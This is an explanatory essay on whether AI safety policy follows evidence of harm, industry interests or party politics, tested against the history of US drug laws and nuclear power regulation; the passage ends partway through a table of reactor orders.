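# What drives AI safety policy: evidence of harm, or political and commercial interests

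## The competing explanations and how to tell them apart

AI safety policy consists of laws, executive orders and formal agreements that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Governments have begun to adopt many of these policies, and people disagree about why. Some think lawmakers respond to accidents and evidence of danger, while others think they respond to company money or their party's interests.

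Events in the autumn of 2026 fit none of these views neatly. After a summer of serious incidents, the heads of leading AI companies asked for binding rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the most detailed of their plans "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford its fixed costs and startups could not. Congress passed nothing. Eleven weeks after the first of these appeals, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, counted one voluntary accord and no new laws. This is hard to explain if harm produces law, or if companies get the laws they ask for.

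AI safety policies vary widely, and their causes may vary as much. Some policies govern how chatbots may talk to minors. Others govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a law may define by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue. Parents whose child was harmed by a chatbot can testify before a committee, but lawmakers considering a catastrophe that has not happened can hear only from forecasters.

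### From harm to attention to law

In the incident account, an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, the public and lawmakers notice, and a law follows. The usual version of this account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three streams of activity. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises them. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that their backers present as solutions. The politics stream consists of the party make-up of the government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood.

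The streams usually run separately. A policy window is the short period in which they join, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood make a law possible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention tends to shift suddenly to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch, so the people who succeed are usually those who already had a proposal.

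A focusing event often opens the policy window. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined it more precisely. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will hold people's attention.

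DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit the definition of a focusing event because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not concentrated in one place. The pandemic still had a profound effect on the agenda of Congress. Governments usually learn of slow harms through what Kingdon called indicators, the statistics that show a problem growing. Much of the evidence about AI is of this kind, such as a gradual rise in a test score. A break-in by an AI agent is a better candidate for a focusing event than such a rise.

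The chain can work impressively, as when the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues also report research finding that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that these windows open as experience with a problem accumulates. Attention can also grow faster than harm. Sacks said in September 2026, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". If that were right, fear could still set off the later links of the chain in place of actual harm.

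### From concentrated stakes to favourable rules

The interest-group account starts with who stands to gain or lose. In its founding text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This can happen without bribery. A voter who loses a few dollars to a rule has no reason to learn about it, while a firm that gains millions has every reason to hire people who will. The firm then gets the rule from a political party, which Stigler called the seller, in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions.

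Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it wanted quotas because every new refiner could have claimed a share of a cash subsidy. Stigler hypothesised from this that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of rivals. In AI, the controls to examine are licences, mandatory audits and other costs that a newcomer has to meet before selling anything.

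Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. A rule that an industry likes is therefore captured only if it also harms the public. The phrase has become associated with Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never appears in his article.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into algebra. A politician decides whom to favour, and by how much, so as to maximise a majority M:

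M = n·f − (N − n)·h

N is the number of potential voters and n the number who benefit. The term f is the net probability that a beneficiary gives support, and h is the net probability that someone who pays for the benefit opposes it. Favouring more people adds possible supporters but reduces what each receives, so f falls. Taking more from the losers raises both f and h. The politician stops when the next dollar would provoke as much opposition as support, which happens before the industry gets everything it could use. Peltzman also showed that politicians gain by exploiting differences within each group, so some consumers may gain and some producers lose. A law that contains concessions to an industry's critics therefore does not refute the interest-group account.

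Accidents can matter a good deal even if interests decide everything, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 voters out of 1,000 benefit from a policy, with f at 0.8 and h at 0.03. The majority is 40 − 28.5, or 11.5 votes, even though 950 people lose. Now suppose an accident gets so much news coverage that those 950 people learn, without any effort, what the policy exposes them to. If h rises only to 0.05, the majority becomes 40 − 47.5, or −7.5 votes, and supporting the policy now loses more votes than it gains.

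Stigler's own evidence for his theory was uneven. In his tests of when American states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in ProMarket that Stigler's general claim is false. One of his counterexamples was the 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new cars, which carmakers fought strenuously and the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein acknowledged that Stigler had found something real in some important cases, especially occupational licensing.

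The political scientist James Q. Wilson had similar doubts, and edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), in which nine authors examined nine regulatory programmes. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson wanted to test capture theory against the record of actual agencies. The book's most lasting contribution was a table that sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from a teaching table on a Stanford website, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

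| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many bear the costs** | Client politics (rivers and harbors) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory describes client politics well but entrepreneurial politics badly. Mandatory safety tests for frontier developers look entrepreneurial, since a few companies pay for them and everybody is a little safer. But if the tests also keep out smaller rivals, the large developers get a concentrated benefit and the policy moves to the left-hand column. Sacks and the companies disagree largely about which category the companies' proposal belongs in.

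The question of what drives AI safety policy may have no settled answer yet. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book, relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about the common situation in which nobody knows how costs and benefits will be distributed. This is more true of AI than of most industries. Wilson did not replace capture with another grand theory, and wrote that a single explanation of regulation is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease".

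### Party control and party identity

The partisan account has no single founding text like Stigler's, and it combines two claims. The first is that a bill's fate depends on who won the last election, because the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach a vote and the president can veto what passes. The second is that most voters and many legislators have no settled opinion on a new and technical subject, so they adopt the views of leaders in the party they identify with. For example, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", which gave Republicans without a view of their own a position they could adopt.

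Parties can also seek out issues that party competition has largely ignored, a strategy that Hobolt (2015), writing about Western Europe, calls issue entrepreneurship. On that view, a party could make AI a partisan issue because it expected to gain from doing so, whether or not there had been an accident.

Stigler's theory also includes parties, but as competing suppliers. If one charges too much, voters can elect another that charges less, and the industry still gets roughly the policy it wanted. In the partisan account, the parties want different policies, so a change of majority changes the policy.

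### Four questions inside "driven by"

Much of the disagreement about what drives a policy comes from combining at least four questions into one: what put the subject on the agenda, what shaped the text, what decided whether it passed, and what decides how firmly officials enforce it.

Policy scholars already distinguish some of these stages of policymaking. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats getting an idea considered and getting it formally adopted as separate achievements, each with its own strategies. Sunstein complains that Stigler conflated legislation with regulation. A campaign donation might sway a member of Congress, but it has no obvious counterpart for a civil servant drafting a rule. Enforcement involves still other people. Drawing on Wilson's book, DeLong describes agencies where career hopes and professional training shape decisions, and where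 officials worry first about avoiding a catastrophe they could be blamed for.

Different causes can easily explain different stages of the same law. For example, a death might put chatbots on the agenda, a trade association's lawyer might supply the definition of "chatbot", a majority leader might schedule the vote, and three years later an agency's budget might determine whether anyone checks compliance. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a similar sequence, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which new technology brings wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches the companies already in the market. Dickinson is arguing against technology-specific laws and picks historical examples that suit the argument, but the claim is useful because it separates the cause that puts a law on the agenda, fear, from the cause that shapes its text, incumbents.

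### Observations that separate the accounts

The best method for explaining a single law is process tracing, which means following the decision through its documents to see which cause acted at each step. Five kinds of observation are worth looking for, and some are much more useful than others.

Timing is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. A law passed months after a disaster is consistent with the view that harm drives policy, but disasters are common enough that one precedes almost any law, and lobbyists and party leaders can time their efforts to follow one. Timing is more informative when it conflicts with one of the explanations. If a bill stalls through two accidents and advances a month after an election, the accidents probably did not decide its passage.

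Earlier drafts are better evidence because they are dated. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a federal AI bill by June 4, 2026, before the summer's incidents. The bill already contained preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. The incidents therefore could not have prompted that clause. This fits Kingdon's theory, in which the proposal exists before the window opens, but it rules out the simpler explanation that lawmakers see a harm and then design a remedy. The passages that changed between the versions before and after an incident deserve the closest reading.

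The wording of a rule can also show who gains from it. In an example from Stigler's article, Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so the distinction makes sense only as protection for railroads, which competed with trucks running between two stations. The evidence across all the states was more mixed. Weight limits were looser where the average rail haul was long and trucks threatened railroads less, but they were also looser where the roads were better, as we would expect if legislators were trying to protect the roads.

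Small firms can also gain from regulation. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received allocations equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would suggest. An exemption for small AI developers could therefore result from their own lobbying, just as a costly audit rule could result from lobbying by large developers.

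Votes can help tell these explanations apart. A split along party lines supports the partisan account, while a split in which members of both parties vote with their districts' main employers supports the interest-group account. A lopsided majority soon after a disaster fits the incident account. But many bills never get a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer and none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. For such bills, the evidence is in who controlled the calendar and what they said about it.

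Some harms produce no law, and people tend to forget them because they leave no legislative history. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, do not often change policy. One reason they give is that on bitterly contested subjects each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem. Corporate scandals have a similar record. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, whose book is the subject of the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, find that scandals can rouse the public against big business, but that it is uncertain whether new policy will follow, especially in the United States. Anyone who studies only the disasters that led to laws will overestimate how often disasters change policy. Telling the explanations apart requires comparing how often laws follow harms with how often they pass without one.

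### A worked example

How much an observation should change an observer's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one account than under the others. Suppose an observer trying to identify the dominant cause of a law starts by giving each account a probability of one third. The legislature passed the law within a year of a disaster. That timing is likely under the incident account, say 80 percent. It is nearly as likely under the other two, say 70 percent each, because firms and parties with a bill ready would use the same occasion. All these numbers are illustrative. The observer then finds that the law exempts one group of firms for no identifiable safety reason. Such an exemption is fairly likely under the interest-group account but not under the other two.

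| | Incident | Interest-group | Partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a law within a year of the disaster | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Probability after seeing the law | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Chance of the exemption | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability after also seeing the exemption | 18% | 62% | 21% |

The observer multiplies each account's old probability by the chance of the observation if that account is true, then rescales the three results to add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding. The law's timing, which most news coverage would emphasize, raises the probability of the incident account from 33 to 36 percent, while the exemption raises that of the interest-group account from 32 to 62 percent.

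The result depends heavily on the words "for no safety reason". Suppose the exempt firms are small ones whose models are clearly less dangerous. A legislature that cared only about harm might exempt them too, and the chance of the clause under the incident account could be 40 percent instead of 15. The final figures would then be 36 percent for the incident account, 48 for the interest-group account and 16 for the partisan one, which is too weak a result to support a firm conclusion. Judging a real law therefore involves much work to find out whether a clause that serves someone's interests also had a legitimate reason.

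The exemption is evidence of what shaped the text, but it is very little evidence of what put the subject on the agenda. The disaster may still be the only reason the legislature took it up. The calculation is more accurate if the observer does it separately for each of the four questions.

### True evidence from interested parties

The two explanations overlap because the people who give lawmakers evidence often have a financial interest in the policy too. AI companies know the most about what their unreleased models do, so a legislature that wants evidence of danger has to get much of it from firms with a stake in what it shows. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that capture need not involve corruption and often works through such gaps in expertise and through the movement of staff between industry and government.

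Sunstein calls one version of this "epistemic capture." Regulators come to believe something false, or only part of the truth, because of who talks to them, not because anyone threatens or pays them. Partial truth is harder to detect, since every statement in it may prove true when checked.

A claim may be true and a rule may be good even when the people promoting them stand to gain. Sunstein gives the example of companies that already install a safety feature and want the government to make their competitors install it too. Their motive is commercial, but the rule may still be worth having, and only its costs and benefits can settle that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

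The evidence of a danger and the proposed remedy need separate checks. Outside testers can try to reproduce a danger that a company reports, and if they succeed, it no longer matters who reported it first. But even if a company has proved that its model can break into other firms' computers, lawmakers may still ask why it recommends the same audit it already carries out.

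## Drug regulation: disasters that passed bills already written

American drug laws have a much longer documented history than AI laws, which makes the competing explanations easier to check. Congress passed major drug laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or a mass injury. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes how this pattern gave rise to a "tragedy narrative" of regulation, a version of the incident account and a rival to capture theory. The record supports only part of that narrative, because in each case people had wanted new regulatory powers for years before the event, and the powers Congress granted did not always fit the harm.

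### The 1906 Act and its gaps

Campaigners had been asking Congress to act on adulterated food and drugs since the 1880s. Some of the early pressure was commercial. Between 1887 and 1892 hundreds of petitions opposed compound lard, in a dispute between states that produced cottonseed oil and states that raised hogs. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and a campaign by popular magazines finally helped the Pure Food and Drugs Act pass in 1906. The Act's causes are still debated. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* distinguishes three broad views of why federal regulation emerged in this period, only one of which explains it as protection of the public.

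The Act did little about drugs. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) says that Harvey Wiley, the government chemist often called the Act's father, expected his staff to find violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then correct them. The Act prohibited false labels but not dangerous drugs. In 1912 Congress banned false claims of a cure, but only if they were also fraudulent. The maker of Banbar, a horsetail extract sold for diabetes, was acquitted under that rule, although a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

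### Five years of bills

The effort to replace the Act began inside the government in 1933. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the weaknesses of the old law, obtained President Roosevelt's approval to revise it, and set up a drafting group. One member, the law professor David Cavers, later wrote a history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, and admitted to being "a biased judge". According to Cavers, the group got its ideas mainly from FDA officials. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on June 12, 1933, without having read all of it.

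The FDA could not legally spend public money to influence Congress. Instead, its officials assembled an exhibit of products, including Banbar, that the agency could not act against under the old law. A columnist named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors", and furious attacks from manufacturers helped publicize it.

Almost every congressional district had some business that the bill affected. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and Cavers found only one front-page story about the bill in the *New York Times*, on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Makers of proprietary medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. Vick Chemical of North Carolina was prominent in that effort, and Lambert of Missouri, which made Listerine, had the same aim. Senators Josiah Bailey of North Carolina and Bennett Clark of Missouri argued for an amendment to limit these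 seizures, which passed in April 1935 by 44 votes to 29, not along party lines. These events are very direct evidence for the interest-group account.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency that already policed advertising, also lobbied to avoid sharing that power. Sam Rayburn, the House majority leader, said that in his 23 years in Congress nobody had lobbied more on any bill than the FTC had on this one. In June 1936 the House sided with the FTC by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died in that Congress.

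### The clause that the elixir deaths produced

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The "Elixir Sulfanilamide" killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. FDA staff recovered almost all of the 240 gallons the company had distributed, but they had the legal power to do so only because the label was false. An elixir has to contain alcohol, and this product had none.

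Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an account from the FDA's own magazine, says that most of the arguments about the bill had ended by 1937 and that the deaths hastened its enactment. Cavers shows that the deaths also changed the bill's text. The earlier bills kept the old system, in which the FDA acted after a violation, and did not make companies prove a new drug safe before selling it. Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the deaths would have occurred even if Congress had passed one of these bills. Cavers believed that licensing products in advance would have protected consumers much better but had no chance in Congress.

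After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that barred a new drug from interstate commerce until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a fuller House version became part of the main bill. A company now had to submit its safety tests, and it could sell the drug after 60 days unless the government objected or took more time. The draft that had been waiting since 1933 did not include this power over new drugs, but it gave Congress a bill to add it to.

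A hundred deaths were enough to get a safety clause through without debate, but opponents kept fighting over the rest of the bill. In March 1938, some months after the deaths, Congress left food and drug advertising with the FTC. The deaths also gave the FDA no advantage over apple growers, who worried about limits on lead and arsenic residues. The growers then persuaded a House committee to add a new way of challenging regulations in court, which would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a rule nationwide. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with that provision. The House passed the bill with the provision anyway on June 1, and negotiators from the two chambers softened the provision before Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25.

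### How officials presented the victims

Cavers writes that the bill never attracted wide public attention, and that five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. His account is quite different from the tragedy narrative, in which an aroused public forces Congress to act. Few of the many people who had heard of the poison had also heard of the bill, so someone had to connect the two.

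Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and co-author of the study of policy tragedy, argues in a history of the FDA that its officials did this deliberately. "The Conquering Bureaucracy," Keith Whittington's review of that book in *Reason*, describes how the story changed. At first the press played down the deaths as those of Black southerners taking a drug for venereal disease. Early reports from the American Medical Association and the manufacturer stressed that one group of patients had seen a "Negro" doctor. Wallace then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after her mother gave her the elixir for a sore throat. FDA officials took reporters along as they hunted for the remaining bottles and argued that the case showed the need for government licensing of new drugs.

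Reviewers of Carpenter's book disagree about how far this misrepresented the victims. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals?*, writes that Black men with venereal disease were by far the largest group. Whittington calls this inaccurate because the company sold the elixir nationally and for many ailments. Children were nearly a third of the dead, so the girl's death was not unusual. But Wallace still chose to publicize the death most likely to move white voters and their representatives.

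Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, draws on such episodes to argue that the FDA's image as a protector of patients became a source of power in itself. Companies feared the agency, and politicians, doctors and firms invoked its good name to promote their own proposals. Officials with their own ideas about good policy, and a public standing that helps them get it, are a cause that the incident, interest-group and partisan accounts mostly leave out.

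The theory explains the agency's rise better than its later troubles. Carpenter himself thinks the FDA's power had faded by 2010, and Melnick finds it hard to see how reputation accounts for that. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the book's historical scholarship but finds it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. Reputation is also difficult to observe separately from the power it is supposed to explain, because an agency that wins its disputes will usually look respected.

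### Thalidomide and a remedy for a different problem

The 1962 amendments began with Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry's prices and alleged monopolies. The hearings also brought criticism of the industry's advertising and of the poor evidence that many of its drugs worked. They led to hostile headlines and a bill, but the bill was unlikely to pass in a strong form until news of thalidomide reached the American public.

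Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe and Australia. Very few victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had held up the application to sell it in the United States. Congress was therefore responding to a disaster that the 1938 Act had largely kept out of the country. The case doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because the injuries emerged slowly and mostly affected citizens of other countries.

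A *Washington Post* article made Kelsey famous as an American heroine. Melnick writes that the story came from congressional staff who were promoting the legislation, not from investigative reporting. Congress soon passed the amendments unanimously.

The main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which is an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug was unsafe and the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs. The demand for proof of efficacy came from the hearings and from FDA officials. On Carpenter's account, those officials had been judging efficacy for years, reasoning that nobody can call a drug safe for its intended use without knowing whether it works. Opponents had objected that the 1938 Act gave the FDA no such authority. Kefauver lost much of what he had wanted. His bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after a few years, and Congress left that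 out. Thalidomide helped the proposals that supporters could present as drug safety, whether or not they would have prevented the injuries, but it didn't help the proposal about prices.

### What the 1962 law cost, and who gained

Peltzman, who later put Stigler's theory into algebra, tried to measure whether the amendments had made patients better off. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted new drugs before and after the law. Some were new chemical entities, which are drugs whose single active compound nobody has marketed before. The others were mostly new combinations or versions of existing drugs. The figures are yearly averages.

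| | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones did not work. Peltzman therefore compared the money patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs with the consumer surplus they lost on effective drugs that never arrived. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a drug is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. He used expert evaluations to judge how many drugs were ineffective. The losses greatly exceeded the savings, and the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, adds that he found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs.

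Such studies met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers, according to an essay on the Cato Institute's website. Comparing the years before and after a law can also attribute to the law the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and here the thalidomide scare itself could have made companies and doctors more cautious. Nor can the amendments explain all of the decline in other new drugs (second row of the table), which had already fallen by about a third before the amendments could have had any effect. The decline in new chemical entities (first row) is harder to explain away, because they held steady until 1962 and then dropped by more than half. Unless the scare caused most of that drop, it also counts against the view that the amendments only confirmed what the FDA was already doing.

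For the interest-group account to hold, established companies must have gained from the law and helped to bring it about. There is some evidence that they gained. Peltzman estimated that weaker competition from new drugs cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices, and companies with drugs already on the market would have received much of that. Firms that adopted the FDA's methods also did well. According to Carpenter's history, Merck earned the agency's trust and got relatively quick approvals, while the company that had applied to sell thalidomide faced more sceptical reviews.

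But the same companies had to pay more to develop their next products, and the evidence that they sought the law is weak. In Pharmaceutical Executive's interview *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, Carpenter says that capture fails to explain most of the agency's history because the industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its new powers. Similarly, Cavers noticed that reputable manufacturers in the 1930s stood to benefit from higher standards, but most of them feared the new burdens more. An advantage that companies discover after a law has passed may explain why they later defend it, but it cannot explain why Congress passed it.

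### Patients who wanted faster approval

The losses Peltzman estimated had no obvious victims, since a patient cannot protest about a drug that nobody developed. AIDS changed this in the 1980s, because patients with a fatal disease knew which drugs were under review and blamed the FDA for the delay. The criticism was unprecedented, although Carpenter thinks much of it was aimed at the Reagan administration and that the agency had been unusually flexible. Cancer patients and their doctors applied similar pressure. This pressure seems to have sped up some reviews, since drugs that interest Congress or national newspapers tend to move through review faster.

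Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund the review of their drugs, and the FDA works to deadlines. Patients and companies both wanted faster decisions. Many patients were visibly suffering, and companies could calculate the commercial benefit of earlier approval to the day. Because both groups wanted speed, the law's purpose does not show which of them had more influence over it.

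Carpenter and two colleagues later studied how the deadlines affected safety. Drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were up to seven times more likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The researchers found no sign that these drugs had been riskier from the start. The size of the effect is less certain, because the journal published corrected estimates a few months after the study, according to Carpenter's list of publications. Even a large effect would not prove capture, because the harm would have to be weighed against the benefit of earlier approval to patients who need the drug.

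### Agenda, text and passage

Party control explains little about the history of the 1938 Act. Democrats held the White House and large majorities in both chambers for the whole five years, yet the bill kept failing. Bailey and Clark, who weakened it in the Senate, were Democrats, as was Copeland. Carl Mapes, the senior Republican on the House committee, was one of its most determined defenders. Roosevelt's priorities probably mattered more. He sent Congress one message in support of the bill and never gave it the backing that other New Deal laws received.

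Drug regulation was on the agenda before either disaster. FDA officials had put it there in the case of the 1938 law, and Kefauver in the case of the 1962 law, each with help from critics of the industry. The disasters made it harder to vote no. In 1938 even this effect may have been smaller than it looks, because Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some law would pass. Even opponents expected one and were trying to keep it narrow. Without the elixir, Congress would probably have passed a law on labels, adulteration and cosmetics a little later, with no check on new drugs before sale.

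That check is the strongest evidence in this history that harm can shape a law's text, because it addressed the failure that killed people and appeared only after they had died. But a law that follows a disaster may not have been shaped by it. Supporters of the 1962 efficacy rule had wanted it before they heard of thalidomide.

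## Nuclear power: what the Three Mile Island accident changed and what it did not

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 is probably the best-known American example of an accident that changed policy. It changed how companies run reactors. But before 1979, regulation had already become much stricter and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey questions the usual account that the accident also began the long decline of the country's nuclear industry.

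### A regulator with an industry to build

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. Congress was more worried about falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain than about electricity. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency, both to promote commercial reactors and to protect the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that one agency could not do both. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology before it could develop.

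In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor of an advanced design within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, thought there was too little information to say the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. Then, weeks after its chairman had told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking, the AEC voted three to one to issue the construction permit, adding the word "conditional".

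Utilities were still reluctant to build without more insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor, more than any other industry could get but perhaps too little for a serious accident. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined total. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) lists among its aims "to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". The cap still exists, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts it at about $16.3 billion per incident. Most of that would now come from reactor owners, who would pay up to $165.9 million for each reactor.

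Price-Anderson is a clear case of what Wilson called client politics. A few companies benefited, while taxpayers and any future victims whose losses exceeded the cap bore the cost. The Act relieved companies of a risk before anyone had died, unlike the 1938 drug law, which put a new duty on companies after deaths. It fits Stigler's theory less well, because officials were courting an industry that barely existed. Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit permit, added clauses that made the expert committee permanent and required it to publish its reports. They also required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance. Opponents of nuclear power later used such hearings to fight individual plants.

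### Stricter regulation without an accident

Utilities ordered 65 reactors between 1966 and 1968, many of them far larger than any in operation. Experts could no longer be sure that the building around such a reactor would hold if the core melted, so safety now depended on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test core was only nine inches long and differed from a real one in many ways, but the result was still disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep it quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. After the news got out, the AEC held hearings that filled more than 22,000 pages. The test result and the attempt to hide it thus led to new standards without an accident, and *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson,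 2022) notes that the AEC applied them even to reactors it had already licensed, which was rare.

Local opposition had already helped to stop plants in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s. Environmental groups then raised concerns about the warm water and radiation that reactors released. From 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to rely on other agencies' assessments. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to assess the effects itself. James Schlesinger, whom President Nixon had just made chairman, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. Schlesinger told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

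Benson measured how long licensing took before and after the ruling. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months if they ended before the ruling, 40 months if they were under way at the time, and 33 months if they began later. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months for reviews that ended before the ruling to 46 for those under way. The ruling cannot explain all of this, since reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s, but the accident explains even less. Almost all of the increase in permit times came before the accident, since the government issued only two construction permits in 1979 and none in the following years. The accident's effect on operating licences is harder to judge, because some reviews that began in the later 1970s were still under way when it happened.

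State politics mattered too. After the ruling, but not before it, more liberal states filed many more documents in operating-licence cases than other states did. Reviews with heavier state participation took about 9 percent longer, although Benson cautions that such correlations do not prove causation. An earlier study by Cohen, which Benson summarises, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Hearings with objections about preventing or containing accidents still took about 11 months longer than others. Cohen concluded that the regulators' own uncertainty about safety was the main source of delay.

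In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reform had support from people with opposite aims. Critics had long objected that the AEC regulated an industry it also promoted, while Nixon, who provided the immediate push, wanted an agency that could license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo.

### Orders and cancellations

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* includes a table of how many reactors American utilities ordered and cancelled each year. The left half covers the years before the accident.

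| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 1980 | 0 | 15 |
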